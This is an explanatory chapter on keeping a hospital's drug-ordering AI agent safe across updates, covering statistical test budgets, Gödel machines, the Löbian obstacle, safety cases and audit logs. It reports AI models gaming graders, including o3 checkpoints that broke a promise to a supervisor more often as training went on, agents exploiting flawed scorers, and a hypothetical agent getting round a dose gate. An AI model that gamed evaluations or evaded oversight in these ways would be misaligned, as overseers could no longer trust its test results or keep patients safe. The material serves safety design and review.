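### The arithmetic of repeated tests

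A hospital that updates its agent every month repeats this kind of test with each update. If each bad update has a 5% chance of passing and the supplier sends 100 bad updates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) limited the total probability of error over *k* updates to 2δ for any *k*, where δ is the error probability allowed per update. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to *k*δ after a reader noticed the mistake. If δ is 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% at the twentieth update.

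To keep the total at 5% over endless updates, the engineers can give the *k*th update a fraction 6/(π²*k*²) of the 5%. These fractions shrink with each update and add up to exactly 1, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this schedule for self-improving AI.

Suppose the hospital will release an update only if it can show that the agent makes a harmful order less than once in 10,000. As with the replayed cases, the engineers need enough independent failure-free trials, *n*, to bring 0.9999^*n* down to 5%, which takes about 30,000 for a single update. Update *k* has to meet a stricter level:

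| Update | Share of the 5% | Failure-free trials needed | Days of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single update | 100% | 30,000 | 15 |
| 1st in an endless series | 61% | 35,000 | 17 |
| 10th | 0.61% | 81,000 | 40 |
| 100th | 0.0061% | 127,000 | 64 |
| 1,000th | 0.000061% | 173,000 | 87 |

The number of trials required for an update grows slowly, by about 46,000 for each tenfold increase in the number of updates. Still, by the hundredth update, the hospital's 2,000 orders a day would supply enough fresh cases for only about six updates a year. The real wait between updates would be longer, because orders for the same patient aren't independent trials.

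A good update may also fail the test. An agent that makes a harmful order once in 100,000 trials is ten times better than required, but it has only a 28% chance of completing 127,000 trials without a failure. The hospital could allow a few failures if it runs more trials and sets the number of failures allowed in advance.

Reusing old cases would save time but weaken the test. If the engineers see which cases the last version got wrong and fix those errors, the next version will do better on these cases than on new patients.

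### Gödel machines

Proof would avoid this accumulation of error because a valid proof has no error rate. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel.

The program starts with axioms that describe its own code, its hardware, its environment and a measure of success. While part of it works on its task, another part searches for proofs about possible rewrites of its code. It makes a rewrite only after proving that doing so has higher expected success than continuing unchanged. Continuing includes searching for a better rewrite, so the proof must also show that waiting isn't worthwhile. The rewrite may change any part of the program, including the search for proofs.

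The axioms can contain probabilities, so uncertainty is no obstacle in principle. Wu and colleagues note that the practical difficulty is getting the necessary model and proof for a complex learning system. The hospital's agent would have to prove that new weights lead to better results for patients, and nobody has a model of patients that could support such a proof.

### The Löbian obstacle

A deeper problem arises when a system must approve a successor that reasons the same way. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that an action is safe. It designs a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. Before switching it on, the agent tries to prove that everything the successor does will be safe.

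The agent can prove that the successor acts only when T proves an action safe. It must then infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe", for every action the successor might take. Löb's theorem, from 1955, blocks that step. If T is strong enough to describe arithmetic, it can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P.

T can't prove "if T proves P, then P" for every statement P. If P is "0 = 1", this statement is equivalent in T to "T never proves 0 = 1", because T proves that 0 doesn't equal 1. Proving it would therefore mean that T proves its own consistency, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do so.

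The agent can therefore approve only the successor's actions that it can prove safe one by one, which defeats the purpose of building a faster successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. The successor could use weaker axioms, which the agent can prove sound, but each later successor would need weaker axioms still, so an agent that starts with ten extra axioms of trust runs out after ten generations.

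*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting an agent's successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about their own reasoning, and offers two logics that avoid this. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this line of research, proposes keeping one level of the learning system fixed and letting everything below it grow powerful.

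The hospital's gate is a fixed level of this kind. The gate itself compares the ordered dose with the limit, so it doesn't rely on any agent's proofs. The engineers' proof about that comparison covers every successor, however the successor reasons. R3 has no such comparison, so a system that approved its own successors' judgements about harm would still face the obstacle.

### Statistical tests for self-improving agents

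Recent self-improving agents rely mostly on benchmark scores instead of proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that a coding agent's benchmark score poorly predicts how well its later self-modifications will turn out.

Wu and colleagues replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate. The system proposes a change, freezes it and compares the new version with the current one on fresh cases. The evidence works like a gambler's stake that starts at 1 and might, for example, grow by half whenever the new version does better on a case and shrink by half whenever it does worse. If the new version is no better on average, the stake's expected value doesn't grow, so the stake is a supermartingale, like V for the sedative pump. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. Eight wins in a row take the stake past 20, to 25.6, and the system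 can accept the change at once with the guarantee intact.

In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each, Wu and colleagues had the system tune a small numerical program. When the system accepted every change that looked better on eight cases, it accepted at least one that brought no improvement in 76.5% of runs. When changes required certificates, this never happened. Certificates raised the final success rate only from 75.8% to 77.7% and required about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change separately at the 5% level, without a shared budget, did just as well in this experiment. The shared budget provides a guarantee that separate tests lack, but the experiment doesn't show a practical benefit from it.

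A small error budget makes the test more likely to reject real improvements. In another calculation, the test had a 29% chance of accepting one modest improvement at the 5% level, but less than a 5% chance at the level reserved for the tenth attempt. Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier and tested two proposed changes to it. The first gained 11.9 percentage points on newly drawn data and passed. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but in the final comparison it did better than the existing version on 401 cases and worse on 405, so the system kept the existing version.

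*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses a looser standard to accept more improvements. Its method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably bad, instead of the chance that any bad update gets through. In tests with two models on three sets of questions and programming tasks, 46% of the updates accepted on a higher score alone were not real improvements. With TRUST, that share fell to 2.8%, and the agents also ended with higher average scores. A language model decides how much of the error budget to assign to each candidate update, but must do so before it gets the test results, so its mistakes can't break the guarantee.

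The looser standard suits a coding assistant better than a hospital. A 5% limit on the share of bad updates would allow five in every hundred accepted updates, and each might harm patients. TRUST also allows small losses, because it counts an update as bad only if the new version is worse than the current one by more than a set tolerance. If each version may be one percentage point worse than the last, the agent could be 20 points worse after 20 updates. Wu and colleagues cite work by Jean Feng and colleagues, who studied this decline in medical software under the name "bio-creep". The hospital can prevent it by also comparing each new version with the one it first approved.

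All these methods need a part that the agent can't change. In Wu and colleagues' design, the agent may not rewrite the evaluator, the test data or the record of the error budget. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) lets an agent rewrite its entire proof-finding method, while a fixed copy of Lean determines which proofs are accepted. *Infinity Machine* (2026) keeps its scoring programs out of the agent's reach and holds any unusually large gain for review, since the agent may have found a flaw in the scoring. Two of its scoring programs had exploitable flaws for a full iteration before anyone fixed them.

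*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent that can change how it learns could keep performing well while becoming harder to correct. If the set of models it can become grows without limit, it may no longer be able to generalize from a finite amount of feedback to new cases.

### How training shifts dispositions

The statistical tests assume that a model behaves the same way in the test as on the ward, but training can undermine that assumption. During training, an automated process called a grader scores the model. A model that does whatever it believes the grader rewards behaves identically to one that does what its developers want, as long as the behavior it believes is rewarded is also what the developers want.

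Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

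They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The difference due to beliefs about the grader rose from 16 to 78 percentage points during training meant to make the model more capable.

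The trend was stronger on some tasks than others, and models that have had safety training may behave differently. But if a hospital approves updates by their test scores, an update could pass 127,000 trials because the model had become better at recognising what the test rewards.

The engineers can make the test harder to recognise by running the new version alongside the old one on live orders, with only the old version's orders going to the pharmacy. A capable model might still detect that nobody is using its orders, so the hospital should keep measuring harm after the release.

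### A record of each update

Investigators will want to know which version wrote an order and how it came about. *AuditableLLM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that records each update to a language model in a hash chain. For the hospital, an entry might contain the hashes of the old and new weights, the hash of the training data, the test results and the name of the person who approved the release.

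The chain can't show that the recorded data produced the new weights. To check that, somebody would have to repeat the training, and rounding differences between chips could change the result slightly even if the record were accurate. The chain also doesn't reveal unrecorded updates. The hospital can close that gap with attestation, by having the pharmacy refuse orders from any model whose hash is missing from the record of approved updates.

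### Amending the rules

The rules also need updates. R1 began without a daily limit, and the smart home's rules would have stopped the system from evacuating people during a fire. Those mistakes would be permanent on a ledger that nobody can alter, like the one Carlson proposed for an AI's ethics. But anyone who can correct R1 can also raise the painkiller limit from 15 to 30 mg per kilogram, and the gate will enforce the new limit just as strictly.

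An AI system can help find outdated rules, and AWS Greenlight already drafts rules for customers to approve. The AI system shouldn't approve rules itself, because a system that is free to rewrite its rules can eliminate every violation by weakening them. To limit this, *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) proposes that the designer protect part of each rule and set a range for the numbers in the rest. An AI model may propose changes within those limits, and a separate program activates a change only if cases collected after the proposal support it. A shared error budget covers all changes over the system's life.

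Lanotte warns mainly that a good average can hide failures in critical cases. Suppose nurses must respond in time to at least 90% of low-oxygen alarms, and the AI proposes a new rule. Of the next 1,000 alarms, 950 are routine, and nurses respond in time to 930 of them. The other 50 are critical, and nurses respond in time to only 20. The new rule passes with 95% overall, even though nurses did not respond in time to 60% of the critical alarms. Lanotte therefore requires a separate test on the protected cases. Because only one alarm in 20 is critical, collecting a given number of critical cases takes about 20 times as many alarms. So far Lanotte has tested the method only on synthetic data.

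The method also prevents a new rule from loosening obligations that arose under an old one. If an alarm sounds while version 3 requires a response within five minutes, the nurse has five minutes to respond, even if version 4 takes effect a minute later and allows ten.

Statistics still can't determine whether a rule should change. If the ward loses staff and responses slow, a longer deadline will fit the new data better. Lanotte acknowledges that a monitor can't tell a harmless change in conditions from a real decline in safety, so a person has to decide.

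Under versioned approval, a pharmacist drafts version 4 of R1 and a solver checks it for conflicts. The engineers list every order from the past month that the new version would have treated differently. Two named people then sign the new version's hash, and the gate loads no version without both signatures. Version 3 stays available in case version 4 blocks orders that patients need. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the kind of record this requires, an append-only log of what changed, when, and who authorised it.

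The alternative is a vote by smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Nine people might each hold a cryptographic key, and the program would replace a rule once five of them had voted for the change. No manager could then change a rule alone or in secret, which is an advantage over requiring two signatures from people the manager can dismiss.

But the contract checks only how many keys approve a change, not who holds them or what they know. Someone who steals or buys five keys controls the dose limits, and if five holders lose their keys, nobody can correct a mistake. A bug in the contract could have either effect. Voting is also slow. If a manufacturer warns at 02:00 that a limit is dangerously high, two pharmacists on call can lower it within minutes, while a change through the contract has to wait for five votes. An emergency key would solve that problem, but its holder could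 then change the limits alone, which the vote was supposed to prevent.

Versioned approval is the better choice for dose limits, where a few people have the expertise and the hospital can hold them responsible. The panel that decides how to weigh a bleed against a stroke should vote, but it doesn't need a blockchain to do so. A smart contract makes more sense when several hospitals share a set of rules and none trusts another to count the votes.

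The hospital can get much of the contract's openness by sending the hash of every new version to the outside witnesses that already hold its log checkpoints. It can also make dangerous changes harder than cautious ones. For example, one pharmacist could lower a limit immediately, but raising it would require two signatures and a day's wait. A lower limit can leave patients in pain, so it should expire after 24 hours unless a second pharmacist confirms it.

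If the AI team can edit the list of people who may sign, it can approve its own changes. The hospital should also, therefore, put the pharmacy department in charge of the list and require an outside signature, perhaps the regulator's, for each new name.

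## Judging a claim of provable safety

Suppose the hospital asks the health regulator for permission to keep using its agent, and the application describes the agent as "provably safe". The reviewer has a few days and can't repeat the engineers' work. But the reviewer can usually identify a weak claim by asking simple questions, most of which require no mathematics.

### Seven questions

For some answers, the reviewer should end the review and reject the claim that the agent is "provably safe". The hospital may still have other evidence that the agent is safe enough to use.

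1. **What exactly is the rule?** The hospital should supply R1 and R2 in logic and in English, with examples of orders that each rule blocks. The review ends if the rule is "do no harm" with no formula behind it, because nobody can have proved that the agent obeys it.
2. **Which system and version does the proof cover?** A good answer gives the hash of the verified gate and the version of the dose table. The review ends if the application makes a claim about the whole agent but the proof covers only the dose cap. The hospital can apply again with a narrower claim.
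3. **What does the proof assume, and what is the evidence for each assumption?** For example, the proof assumes that charts record weight in kilograms, and the hospital can show that the gate holds an order when a patient's weight has jumped. "It assumes nothing" ends the review, since even the dose cap relies on the chart.
4. **What is in the trusted base?** The hospital should name the proof checker, compiler, operating system and chip, with their versions. The reviewer should then check the proof on another computer. If the hospital can't supply a proof that outsiders can check, the review ends.
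5. **How could an action reach a patient without passing the gate?** The reviewer should expect a list that includes chart notes, accounts shared with staff and recently added tools. If the agent has its own password for the pharmacy's computer, the review ends.
6. **Who writes each record?** This matters for claims about what the agent has done, such as "every high-risk order in March had an approval". If the AI team writes all the relevant records, the reviewer can't confirm the claim, and the review ends.
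7. **What happens at the next update?** The review ends if anyone can change the gate, its rules or the agent's tools without repeating the checks. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, warn that suppliers may update a model without notice, so the hospital also needs a way to detect that.

Hospitals will often offer a test score as evidence for an assumption, but a score can make a method look better than it is. Zhao and colleagues reran a benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations, in which the task is to flag those that give an agent more access than it needs. A set of five rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while flagging every configuration scored 0.601. The five rules' score also ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, depending on where the configurations came from. Zhao and colleagues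 advise buyers to ask for separate results for each source, along with the score of a trivial method.

### How a safety case works

The answers to these questions are more useful if the hospital shows how the answers fit together. In dangerous industries, engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) date the safety case's formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry.

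A common format has three elements. Part of the hospital's case might be:

- **Claim:** The agent sends the pharmacy no order above the dose limits.
- **Argument:** The agent's orders can reach the pharmacy only through the gate, and the gate blocks every order above the limits.
- **Evidence:** The pharmacy's access settings, the proof about the gate, and attestation reports showing that the verified gate was running.

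The engineers divide the claim into smaller claims about access and about the gate. They argue for each one separately, dividing it further until they reach claims that evidence supports directly.

People often leave out the argument linking the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in a published template for arguing that an AI model can't help with serious cyberattacks. The template gives evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no reason why that evidence is enough. The hospital would make the same mistake if it attached only 10,000 successful test cases to the claim "the agent is safe".

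Reviewers challenge a safety case by looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting from undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a pharmacy record of a 600 mg order for a 20 kg child. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim that may still be true. For example, the attestation reports may come from a chip whose signing secret researchers have extracted.

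*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes recording every defeater in the safety case, along with how the engineers responded to it. Some engineers also count the defeaters. In the notation described in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 9|10 means that they have resolved nine out of ten. But this count gives every defeater equal weight. If the unresolved one is that the agent has the pharmacy's password, resolving the other nine does little to support the claim of safety.

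*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends including outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. It also suggests prioritizing defeaters by how much damage each would do to the argument, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve.

### Safety cases for AI

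*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Hilton, Buhl and other researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have since promoted this method in *Safety Cases*.

Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for safety cases and apply them to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the only argument available is that the AI does no worse than the existing process. This argument is reasonable if the existing process is good, but often nobody has ever certified that process.

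Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases start too late. Developers finish a model, test it, and argue that it is safe to release because they found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and a successful test flight is only part of the evidence. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that approves what the company had already decided to do. The hospital should therefore start its case when it writes R1 and revise it with every update.

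OpenAI has begun to use safety cases for training as well as release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power. Several senior leaders would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment. On 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

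Outsiders will examine some of the underlying claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and staff, depending on what each assessment needs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but considers it weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

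Apollo's six-person team has four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

As with the hospital's claim about its March orders, confirming the claim about internal use requires a complete record of what the models did. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions, but readers might still have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence.

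### Five assumptions at 1% each

The hospital wants to guarantee that every order the agent sends to the pharmacy obeys R1 and R2. This depends on five assumptions:

1. The rules are right.
2. The gate's code is right.
3. Every order passes the gate.
4. The running system is the verified one.
5. The guarantee survived the last update.

Suppose a proof rests on five assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum, 5%, and it reaches 5% if no two are ever false together. If the assumptions are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. If they can only fail together, from a single cause such as a botched update, it is 1%. A reviewer rarely knows how the failures are connected, and so should use 5%.

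A more certain proof hardly changes this. If the proof had a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, the total would be at most 5.0000001%.

The 5% is the chance that the guarantee doesn't apply, not the share of orders that break a rule. If an assumption is false, there may be no overdoses, or there may be hundreds. Barrett and colleagues compare this kind of confidence to a weather forecaster's record. The forecast is "sunny tomorrow", and 95% is how often the forecaster is right when making such forecasts.

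They did a similar calculation for a seven-component fragment of the cyberattack template. To be 95% confident in the fragment's overall claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in every component. A complete safety case has many more components, and they doubt that anyone can reach such confidence where the evidence consists of judgements about the future. They also tried having language models play a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong.

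Even 1% is hard to justify from experience. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of updates break the guarantee, the hospital would need 299 comparable updates without a failure. At one update a month, that would take about 25 years. The reviewer should therefore treat these percentages as judgements and ask who made them.

With 2,000 orders a day, some chart will certainly be wrong, so it makes no sense to assume a 99% chance that all charts are right. The hospital should instead claim that each order stays within the limit for the *recorded* weight, and separately measure how often recorded weights are wrong.

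### The cheapest assumption to strengthen

To decide what to improve first, the engineers can estimate how much doubt each possible step would remove and how long it would take. These figures are invented:

| Assumption | Next step | Staff days | Chance of being false afterwards | Percentage points removed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rules are right | Pharmacists test them on 300 past cases | 20 | 0.5% | 0.025 |
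| The gate's code is right | Run a second proof checker and attack the code | 4 | 0.8% | 0.05 |
| Every order passes the gate | The pharmacy rejects agent orders without the gate's signature | 2 | 0.4% | 0.3 |
| The running system is the verified one | The pharmacy also demands an attestation report | 5 | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| The guarantee survived the last update | Software repeats the proofs and compares the tool lists | 5 | 0.6% | 0.08 |

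The signature check reduces the total the most per day of work. It takes two days and reduces the total from 5% to 4.4%, because the pharmacy no longer has to trust that engineers have closed every other route to its computer. All five steps together take 36 days and reduce the total to 2.8%.

The rules are probably less certain than the other assumptions, since the first versions of R1 and R2 both had gaps, and that would change the ranking. If the rules have a 20% chance of being wrong, the total is 24%, and perfecting the other four assumptions would still leave 20%. If testing on past cases halved the doubt about the rules, it would remove 10 percentage points in 20 days, or 0.5 a day, the largest reduction per day of any step. Engineers can't do this step by themselves.

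A second safeguard can help more than any of these steps. The risks add up because the guarantee needs all five assumptions. Suppose the pharmacy also runs a dose check from a different supplier, and that check has its own 5% chance of being unsound. If the two are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%. But both checks would read the patient's weight from the same chart, so a weight mistakenly entered in pounds could get past both.

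The hospital could also make a weaker claim. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can be more confident in a modest claim than in a sweeping one. The guarantee above is already modest because it covers orders sent to the pharmacy but not chart notes. The reviewer should therefore ask what the hospital left out to make its claim easier to prove.

### The Ethical Firewall's claims

Thurzo's Ethical Firewall is a concept that nobody has reported building, so a review of it would stop at the question about the system and version. But a reviewer can still judge whether such a design could achieve what Thurzo claims.

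*Provable AI Ethics and Explainability in Medical and Educational AI Agents* claims that a system can check each recommendation against a maximum safe dose before issuing it. This is the paper's most practical claim, and it holds. The paper's claim that the record of decisions is tamper-proof holds only in a weaker form. Outsiders who keep copies of the hashes can detect changes to entries after they are recorded.

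Thurzo also writes that ethical compliance becomes "as irrefutable as arithmetic". In R1, nobody can dispute the comparison between a dose and its limit, but the recorded weight or the dose table may be wrong. So R1 supports the claim only for compliance with a dose limit, and only if the weight and table are correct.

The claim does not follow for ethics in general. Thurzo's example of a formal rule forbids harm "unless higher good", as when a dentist removes the living tissue from a tooth to prevent a heart infection. That exception makes medical sense, but someone has to define "higher good" before a machine can check the rule, and the definition might still permit a sedative ordered only to keep a ward quiet.

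The boldest claim is that "even a superintelligent agent cannot override its core 'do no harm' principle". If all five assumptions held, a gate would enforce R1 even against a superintelligent agent, because no agent can make 600 smaller than 300. But the 1% estimates would no longer apply, because such an agent could search for a false assumption. It might start by exploiting a bug that ordinary orders would trigger once in a century, much as Kumar's false proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. It could also bypass the gate by persuading a nurse to give the dose by hand.

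The claim does not follow for "do no harm", because the agent could cause harm without overriding the principle if it found a harmful action that the formula allows.

Thurzo places the ethical core at the deepest level of the AI's decision-making and rejects an add-on module. This makes the claim of provable safety harder to defend, because a separate module is much easier to protect and verify than part of a large neural network.

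Other claims fail for simpler reasons. The article says the audit trail makes ethical compliance independent of human trust, but people write the axioms, maintain the software and enter the data. It also says the system alerts a clinician if a treatment shows "even a marginal risk of harm". Almost every drug carries some risk, so hospital staff would have to review nearly all 2,000 orders a day. At three minutes each, that is about 100 hours of work a day. The article also calls embedded formal constraints the only viable way to make AI act safely, but its own comparison of proofs and human reviewers finds weaknesses in both and favours combining them.

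Thurzo deserves credit for conceding most of the limits that matter: a proof based on incomplete axioms could "validate harmful decisions", people may stop questioning a system that comes with proofs, an unalterable record doesn't help anyone choose the right rules, and full verification of complex AI remains an open problem. The article sensibly recommends proving what is possible in well-defined settings and monitoring the rest, and the hospital follows much the same plan. But Thurzo still concludes by promising "inherently safe" systems, which those concessions rule out.

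For the hospital, a defensible version of Thurzo's claim would be that version 3 of the gate never sends the pharmacy an order above the dose limits for the patient's recorded weight and kidney function, provided that the listed assumptions hold. This is a much weaker claim than saying the AI is ethical, but the regulator's reviewer could check it.
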